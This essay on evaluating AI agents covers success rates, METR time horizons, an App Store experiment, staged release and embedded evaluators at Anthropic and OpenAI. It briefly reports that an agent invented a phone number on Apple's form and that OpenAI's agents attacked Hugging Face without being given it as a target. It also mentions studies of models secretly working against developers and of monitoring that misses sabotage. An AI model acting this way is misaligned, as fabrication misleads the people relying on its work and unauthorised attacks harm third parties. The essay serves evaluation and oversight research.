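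In the September report, an AI classifier, rather than a person, read the records of each session and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. It updated its method for November. If OpenAI still left out uncertain cases in November, and those were a quarter of the total, the true success rate behind the reported 46% could be anywhere from about 35% to 60%.

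The 35% success rate in October counts only tasks completed without human help. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, and the two reports counted tasks in the same way, agents succeeded at more than 70% of these tasks when those completed with some help are included. That higher figure is more relevant to a researcher who can spare a minute to correct an agent than to a company that wants to leave agents alone overnight.

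This may be why OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said the system works under human direction. The claim is compatible with the success rates, but agents cannot usually be left alone to do several days' worth of work.

### Comparing OpenAI's data with time horizons

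METR's time horizons seem more impressive than the results at OpenAI, where agents failed more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models have a 50% chance of completing checkable tasks that take people as long as 27 hours.

METR's curve makes it possible to put the two sets of results on the same scale. If every task in a band is treated as having the band's middle length (about 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 for the longer, using the geometric mean), the October figures fit

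P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/2.2)^0.66),

where t is the task's length in hours. This gives OpenAI's agents a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, roughly a twelfth of METR's highest figure. Their 80% horizon is only about 16 minutes.

Naam compares the horizons at an 80% success rate, where the benchmark figure is 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times a similar figure from Google. There is good reason to prefer 80%, since few employers would be happy with an assistant that failed half the time. Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, close to the 16 minutes above, and about 6.6 hours on the benchmark.

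The 6.6 hours is Naam's estimate, not a measurement. He used each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, to estimate the corresponding METR horizon. The result is still plausible because, with β equal to 1, a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, so METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours would imply an 80% horizon of just under seven.

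Naam's larger claim, a 133-fold gap between OpenAI's agents and the best models available on 1 September, is much harder to believe. It requires an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. METR's highest 50% horizon in November was about that long, and a model's 80% horizon has to be shorter than its 50% horizon.

Another objection, which Naam discusses, is that researchers may delegate some impossible tasks. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to implement an idea that can't work. METR's tasks are much less likely to be impossible, because people have completed most of them. Impossible tasks have a particularly large effect at the 80% success level, because if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time.

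The table shows how the estimates change if the same share of tasks was impossible in both bands and both months. The last column compares the October figure with a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours.

| Share of tasks that were impossible | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Gap in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 24-fold |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 15-fold |
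| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 9-fold |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 78 minutes | 5-fold |

Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap, but to explain nearly all of it, they would have to make up more than half of the tasks researchers delegated. They have an even larger effect on Naam's claim that real-world horizons are growing far more slowly than benchmark ones. The 80% horizon hardly changed between March and October if no tasks were impossible, but more than doubled if 20% were. The 50% horizon grew quickly even if no tasks were impossible, from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months. METR's figure of 3.6 months is faster, but not dramatically.

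All these horizons are based on two success rates for each month, and the 80% figures extend the curve well below two hours. The horizons are too rough to replace Naam's estimate, but they show how easily it could change.

The length of the tasks is also uncertain. OpenAI estimated how long each would take a person, whereas METR mostly pays people who are new to a project and times them. METR's original 2025 paper on time horizons compared contractors with METR staff on a few problems in code the staff maintained, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A ten-hour job by METR's measure might therefore take an OpenAI researcher who knows the code between half an hour and two hours. If OpenAI's estimates refer to such a researcher, the difference in whose time is counted could alone explain a large part of the gap.

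Researchers choose which tasks to delegate to agents. This is sometimes raised as an objection to Naam, and it could bias the measured success rate in either direction. If researchers mainly delegate what they expect agents to do well, the success rate on all their work would be lower and the gap even larger. But they may also delegate tasks that agents will probably fail, because an attempt takes them almost no effort, and this would make agents look worse than they are. Naam also had no comparable data from Anthropic, whose agents may be more successful than those at OpenAI and Google.

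Naam is probably right that agents do much worse on delegated work than most readers would infer from a time horizon. The maintainers' review supports this, as does METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks. But the number 33 is unreliable because it could fall to single figures under ordinary assumptions about impossible tasks or whose working time counts.

### Whether agents speed up research as a whole

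An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if little is lost when it fails, so success rates alone are not enough to judge how useful agents are. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as deciding which ideas to pursue. It recommends combining several workplace measures, because each has its own weaknesses.

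OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. The median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at the company's public prices. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. But these figures measure how much work agents attempted, so heavy use of an agent that keeps failing would also raise them.

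In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, and METR's study of programmers showed that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In interviews, researchers also complained about agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop".

A more convincing sign is that OpenAI's staff seem to ask each other for technical help less often. One of the company's main support channels has become quieter, and OpenAI does not believe the questions moved to another channel run by people. Attendance at several teams' sessions for troubleshooting experiments also fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements. These changes suggest that agents are solving a common practical problem, but they provide little evidence about whether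 agents have good ideas.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request, with a person supervising. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this estimate. The 26% is a share of all work, so it cannot be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate.

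METR looked for an effect of AI assistance on the final product, Anthropic's models, and found that they were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup, but it had no comparable company working without AI to compare Anthropic with. It also noted that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several interpretations. The speedup was measured on benchmarks, so it may overstate progress on less clearly defined work.

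### A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

These studies mostly measure what an agent does with one ordinary task and little help. With more agents, more time and a reliable way to check their work, the results can be far better than such studies would suggest. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy

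aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but a computer can check a proof only if someone writes out every step in a formal language, including steps that mathematicians normally take for granted. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project to do this in 2024, with funding for five years. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents directed by one researcher finished the job in 11 days.

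Agents that fail most tasks that take four to eight hours when working alone can contribute to a project of this size because the computer rejects every faulty step. If an agent has a 35% chance of proving a step and each try is independent, ten tries will produce a proof about 99% of the time. Nobody has to read the failed attempts, and other agents can safely build on the proof. Consultants choosing between brands and people deciding whether to call an ambulance have no such checker.

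On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of AI-produced mathematical results containing errors that had got past the first check. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. The Rundown AI suggests that AI laboratories may face a similar burden of checking as agents propose more improvements to AI itself.

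The Fermat proof is a single success on a task that suits agents unusually well, since Wiles had already supplied the argument and the formal language made it clear when the proof was finished. It gives no success rate, and a company could not use it to predict how agents would handle its accounts. But someone who had seen only OpenAI's 35% or the Remote Labor Index's 2.5% would probably have thought an 11-day proof impossible. Kapoor and colleagues had a similar reason for asking an agent to publish an app in Apple's App Store, a long task whose outcome they could not have predicted from any standard benchmark score.

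## Evaluation practices that would narrow the gap

Sending an agent through Apple's review process tests it on a long, untidy job of a kind that few benchmarks include. It does nothing about leaked answers, though, and one published app does not give anyone a success rate. Researchers have proposed a remedy for most of the faults that separate scores from performance, and the remedies differ greatly in cost:

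| Fault | Practice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| An average hides failures, and a small lead may be luck | Publish the result on every item, with error margins | Little work, but it may expose test questions |
| The tester tried too little, or spent more than any user would | Report the budget and set-up, with best-case and typical results | More runs |
| Answers have leaked, or the best models all score near the top | Replace questions and retire old tests | Constant writing and checking |
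| The score does not predict useful work | Compare scores with results in use | Experts' time |
| The tasks are too short and tidy | Run open-world evaluations | Skilled people to read logs, and very few cases |
| Failures are too rare or strange to turn up in a test | Monitor systems after release | Some users meet the failures first |
| Outsiders have too little time or access | Embed evaluators, fix testing points, wait before using a model | Slower development and disputes over secrecy |

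### Item-by-item results and error margins

Better reporting would take the least extra work of these practices, because testers have usually collected the data already. In a 2023 article in Science, Ryan Burnell, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues urged researchers to publish a model's result on every test item as well as the average. Readers can then see which kinds of question the model fails, and other researchers can use the results to find faulty questions, as Truong and colleagues did.

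A score also needs a margin of error. If a model gets 85% of 200 questions right, the standard error is

√(0.85 × 0.15/200) = 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about ±5 points, so the model might score anywhere from 80% to 90% on a much larger set of similar questions. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, and getting it down to ±1 point takes about 4,900.

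With item results, people can compare two models much more precisely. Suppose that a rival gets 81% on the same 200 questions. Someone who has only the two averages must treat them as results from separate tests, which puts a margin of about ±7 points on the four-point lead. Someone who has the item results can set aside every question on which the two models did equally well and look at the rest:

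| Questions only the leader got right | Questions only the rival got right | Margin on the four-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | ±3.4 points |
| 24 | 16 | ±6.2 points |

The averages are the same in both rows, but the lead in the top row is probably real, while the lead in the bottom row could easily be luck.

These margins account only for chance in which questions are in the test, and they assume the questions are independent. If the 200 questions were really 50 groups of four near-copies, and the model always got a whole group right or wrong, the margin on the 85% would be ±10 points. No such margin accounts for errors in the answer key or leaked questions. Still, few of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used any such estimate to compare models, so even the simple version would be an improvement.

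The main drawback of publishing test questions along with the results is that future models could train on them. Testers can instead identify each question only by a code number and a category, but then outsiders cannot check whether the questions are any good.

### Budgets, and best-case and typical results

A score is hard to interpret without a stated token limit, since AISI lengthened the best models' time horizons just by allowing more tokens. Testers should report the limit, the scaffold, the number of attempts and whether the model was still improving when it reached the limit. Kapoor and colleagues want testers to treat cost as a result in its own right, and to give figures such as the success rate per dollar next to any best-case demonstration.

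For example, suppose that an agent completes a job in one try out of ten, at $50 a try. The expected cost of one success is $50/0.1 = $500, assuming that checking the results costs nothing. A company can compare that with what it pays a person, and a government worried about misuse can ask whether a criminal would pay that much. Neither could calculate this cost from a headline result that gave only the best run or only the average.

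### Stating what a score is for

Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state in advance which ability they are testing and what a success would imply. They think confusion arose when Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) because nobody had made clear what the project measured. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work compressed into days, while critics saw a compiler well short of what a competent engineer would produce. The project was strong evidence that agents could work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that they could produce software fit for customers.

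Testers can check whether a score predicts useful work. For coding agents, a sensible check is whether maintainers would merge the code. METR found that maintainers would merge about half of the repairs that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. That rate may not hold for a new model that scores 80%, because its extra passes might come from better engineering or from memorised repairs. Maintainers could instead review a random sample of 100 of the new model's passing repairs. If they accepted 50, the estimated acceptance rate would be 50%, give or take 10 points, and the agent would produce a mergeable repair on about 40% of tasks, give or take 8 points. METR's four maintainers reviewed almost three times as many repairs, so a check of this size looks practical for each major model.

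Benchmarks also need to be replaced over time, preferably under a rule that designers set before they know which models it will disadvantage. One possible rule is to retire a benchmark when the best score exceeds the share of tasks that auditors consider sound. For SWE-bench Verified, that share would be about 84% on OpenAI's figures. This rule alone would have taken effect too late, because the best score with a standard scaffold was still below 84% when OpenAI found that models could reproduce some of the fixes from memory. Designers could therefore also retire a benchmark when models start reproducing its answers from memory.

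Replacing tasks stops old and new scores from being comparable, as happened with METR's time horizons in January. Running several older models on the new tasks, as METR did, at least shows how much the scores shift.

### The App Store experiment

An open-world evaluation is a test on one or a few long, real tasks, which people judge by reading closely what the agent did. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish it from a benchmark along five dimensions:

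| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sealed test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks, in many steps that depend on each other |
| Number of tasks | Many | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | Allowed when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability in question |
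| Method of evaluation | One overall score | Close reading of the agent's logs |

A study can count without fitting on every dimension. The C compiler study counts even though its agents worked in a sealed environment. Anthropic's use of agents to find security holes in the Firefox browser does not count, because its main aim was to fix the browser rather than to learn about the agents.

For their own experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the bureaucracy than the programming, since publishing an app involves security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and a review by Apple. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open scaffold, and gave it a virtual Mac, an email account and a developer account. Setup took about eight hours of human work, and two dry runs exposed several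 faults.

The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times. Four interventions were unavoidable because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was needed only because the agent lost track of login details it already had, though it found another way to log in after asking for help.

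The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and the agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without being told to save money, it handed the checking to smaller sub-agents and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

The logs also showed that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, which a pass mark would have hidden. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they were evaluating it and would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this may have encouraged it to invent a number instead of asking. Apple approved the app even though it had a sound switch that did nothing and a badly formatted screenshot, so approval was a fairly weak test of quality, as passing SWE-bench's tests is.

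### How much one success can show

Suppose that the App Store run counts as a success. An agent that succeeds on all n independent tries could still have a true success rate as low as 0.05^(1/n), at the usual 95% confidence level:

| Successes in a row | Lowest plausible success rate | Cost at $1,000 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $1,000 |
| 3 | 37% | $3,000 |
| 10 | 74% | $10,000 |
| 20 | 86% | $20,000 |
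| 59 | 95% | $59,000 |

One success is thus compatible with an agent that fails 19 times in 20. It also doesn't show what the agent would have done if Apple had rejected the app, because Apple raised no serious objections. A large company could afford the amounts in the last column, and a scaffold that checked for replies less often would cut them sharply. But 59 runs would put 59 pointless apps in Apple's queue, and reading the logs properly would take far longer than running the agent. The C compiler cost about $20,000, so 59 runs of that project would cost more than $1 million.

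Kapoor and colleagues accept most of these limits. They do not think such tests can rank models, since two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. Other groups cannot repeat a test exactly because the internet changes, and an agent next year may find an account of this year's test online. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so even careful readers will miss things. Publishing the logs, as Kapoor and colleagues did, lets others look for what the first readers missed. Published accounts are probably also skewed toward successes, because people are more likely to write up an agent that built a browser than one that got stuck.

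For some decisions, though, one success is enough. Apple can start preparing for a flood of automated submissions without knowing whether agents succeed 30% or 90% of the time, and Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published. A company that wants to replace its app developers does need the success rate, and should not estimate it from this experiment.

### Measuring systems in use

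Some failures are too rare for any test before release to catch. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A service with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily.

Developers can make use of this by releasing a system in stages. If the developer first gave the chatbot to 1% of those users for three days, it would have the same 30,000 conversations and the same 95% chance of at least one case. About three people would get dangerous advice, compared with 300 if everyone had the chatbot from the start. This works only if somebody notices the dangerous advice. The people in the Oxford medical trial often could not tell good advice from bad, so a developer that relied on complaints would miss much of the harm.

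Incident reports can reveal what can go wrong, but they are a poor way to estimate how often it does, because nobody knows how many uses went well. Ten reports of an agent deleting someone's files would be alarming if a thousand people had used it, but much less so if ten million had.

Controlled trials measure how often an outcome occurs and what difference the system makes, but they are slow. METR's second trial of programmers took about six months, and some developers refused to work without AI. Companies could avoid such refusals by randomly assigning staff to the old or new model, so that nobody has to give up AI, though the trial would measure only the improvement from one model to the next.

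Evidence from use can also support a conclusion that the evidence before release did not. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found the argument inadequate. The argument relied partly on an internal survey that METR thought too small and too coarse to show much, and in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because it had since tested the model itself and nobody had reported the model automating any major field of research, but such evidence would have come too late if the model had been dangerous.

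### Testing at set increases in computing

To get the evidence in time, Anthropic committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, to test for dangerous abilities each time a model's effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, even in the middle of training. It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. As a safety margin, the tests would raise an alarm at the level of ability a model reaches with a sixth of the compute it needs to become dangerous.

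If a model trained with an amount of compute C does not set off the alarm, the dangerous level should be above 6C. The next test comes at 4C, so training can continue from 4C to 6C, a further 50% increase in compute, while staff run the tests and decide what to do.

This scheme is neat, but it assumes that testers can translate computing power into ability, and the sixfold margin was not very large. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, a single good technique discovered after the test could have used up the whole margin. The three-monthly tests would have caught the resulting gain eventually, but at the current rate of progress, time horizons grow about 1.8-fold in three months.

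In October 2024 Anthropic relaxed the timetable, committing to a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing or six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. In February and August 2026 it published Risk Reports, which set out an argument about how dangerous its models are. A written argument can include evidence that a fixed trigger ignores, such as how staff use a model, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a simple rule, and it depends on what the company puts in. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

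### Evaluators inside the companies

One answer is to let outside evaluators see what the company sees. METR (2025) announced that it would begin assessing whole companies periodically instead of concentrating on single models. It tried this in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies' redactions removed almost nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from what the report points out.

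Interest in embedded evaluators grew after an incident this summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had given them as a target. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model just before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies use their models internally long before releasing them. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators cannot learn about by prompting a model.

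In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff what it calls employee-like access, with company equipment and desks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, but it decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive.

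METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the best test so far of giving outside evaluators access to a company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked for about eleven weeks, held some fifteen interviews and saw internal data on computing, staffing and benchmarks. METR took no payment, and its access let it learn more than any outsider could have learned from public models.

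The public learned much less than METR did because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The published evidence leaves much uncertain, since reasonable analyses of the benchmark data put progress at anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times its earlier rate. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement that progress was about twice as fast as before.

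Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the information could speed up other developers. That reason is both commercial and safety-related, and outsiders cannot tell which concern weighed more. Control over what evaluators study may matter even more than redaction. Halfway through the evaluation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

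### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations and narrower terms. Apollo Research has the largest published role. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models secretly work against their developers, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success). Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

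The fourth organisation, Transluce, gets six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it does not consider this access "employee-like". OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious gap, because the attack on Hugging Face is a large part of why people want embedded evaluators.

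Apollo may not publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the programme, but concludes that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Conversations with staff help evaluators find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the access.

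These restrictions would matter less if someone with authority saw all the findings. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), which follows the non-profit's oversight of the company, committee member Zico Kolter has said that the committee twice formally requested the delay of a model and met no resistance. Outsiders don't know when or why it made these requests. An evaluator whose report goes only to the people who wrote the tests has much less influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings don't affect decisions.

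### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Access is of limited use if a company acts before the evaluators finish. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later, which is long enough for time horizons to double at the current rate.

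In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also try out a regular pause. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, according to the commitment quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

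A well-prepared evaluator could finish a standard set of tests in the two weeks before a model starts helping to build its successor, since METR needs roughly that long for a time horizon test. Two weeks is far too short for an investigation like METR's at Anthropic. Häggström finds the two-week wait absurdly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude led to dangerously capable AI, the waits would add only 84 days. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls instead for a pause in AI research followed by an international agreement.

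These critics are judging the two-week wait as a way to slow AI down, which it clearly does poorly. It is more promising as time set aside for evaluation, provided that a bad result can extend it. Otherwise, the company can resume on the fifteenth day whatever the tests find, and the wait has only delayed its research by two weeks.

### Which practices could keep up

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, this is how much they grow during each evaluation:

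| Evaluation | Time taken | Growth in time horizons meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The App Store experiment | 10 days | 7% |
| METR's time horizon test | Up to 2 weeks | 9% |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | 30% |
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 63% |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months | 116% |
| METR's second trial of programmers | About 6 months | 217% |

Evaluators could run both METR's usual test and something like the App Store experiment between major releases if they had access to each model on the day its training ended and enough staff to work with several companies at once. Fuller reporting would also fit, since it adds almost no time. New long tasks take too long to write for each model as it appears, so test-builders have to start well before they need them.

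Slower evaluation work can still be worthwhile if it studies things that change less often than models do. If Apollo finds that OpenAI's monitoring misses a kind of sabotage, that will probably matter for the next model too. A finding that a particular model saves programmers 18% of their time will go out of date sooner. This is a good reason for METR to move from evaluating single models to evaluating whole companies. It is also a good reason to use long trials to check whether quicker tests predict results in use, rather than to grade the latest model.

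Evaluators also lack staff and common methods. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman said in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and that testing a complete agent, including its software, is expensive. While six METR staff are working at Anthropic, they are unavailable to other developers such as Google. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

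### The cost of delay

Slow evaluation can also cause harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down, but it also describes the death of Amodei's father from a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, some people will die because a useful model came out late. Small developers may also be unable to afford testing, and a company that waits while its competitors release may lose customers to them.

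The effect of a delay depends on whether it postpones only the release or also work on the next model. Suppose a company releases a model every three months and tests each one for four weeks while it trains the next. Users get each model four weeks late, but they still get a new one every three months. At the current rate of progress, they would have a model whose time horizon was about 16% shorter than it would be without the delay. If the company instead stopped all work during each test, the interval between models would grow from three months to almost four, and users would fall further behind with every generation.

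A 16% shorter horizon is easier to justify for a system that could help someone attack a hospital's network than for a slightly better translation tool. It makes sense to delay a model's release to test its most dangerous abilities, and to leave most questions about usefulness until after release, when real users can help answer them. Companies already do roughly this. The approach is weakest for internal use, which begins before release and which a developer can prolong without customers noticing.

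The objection also assumes that the delayed system would have been useful. In the Oxford trial, people did no better with the chatbots than with their usual sources, so a health service that had waited for the results before buying one of them would have lost nothing.
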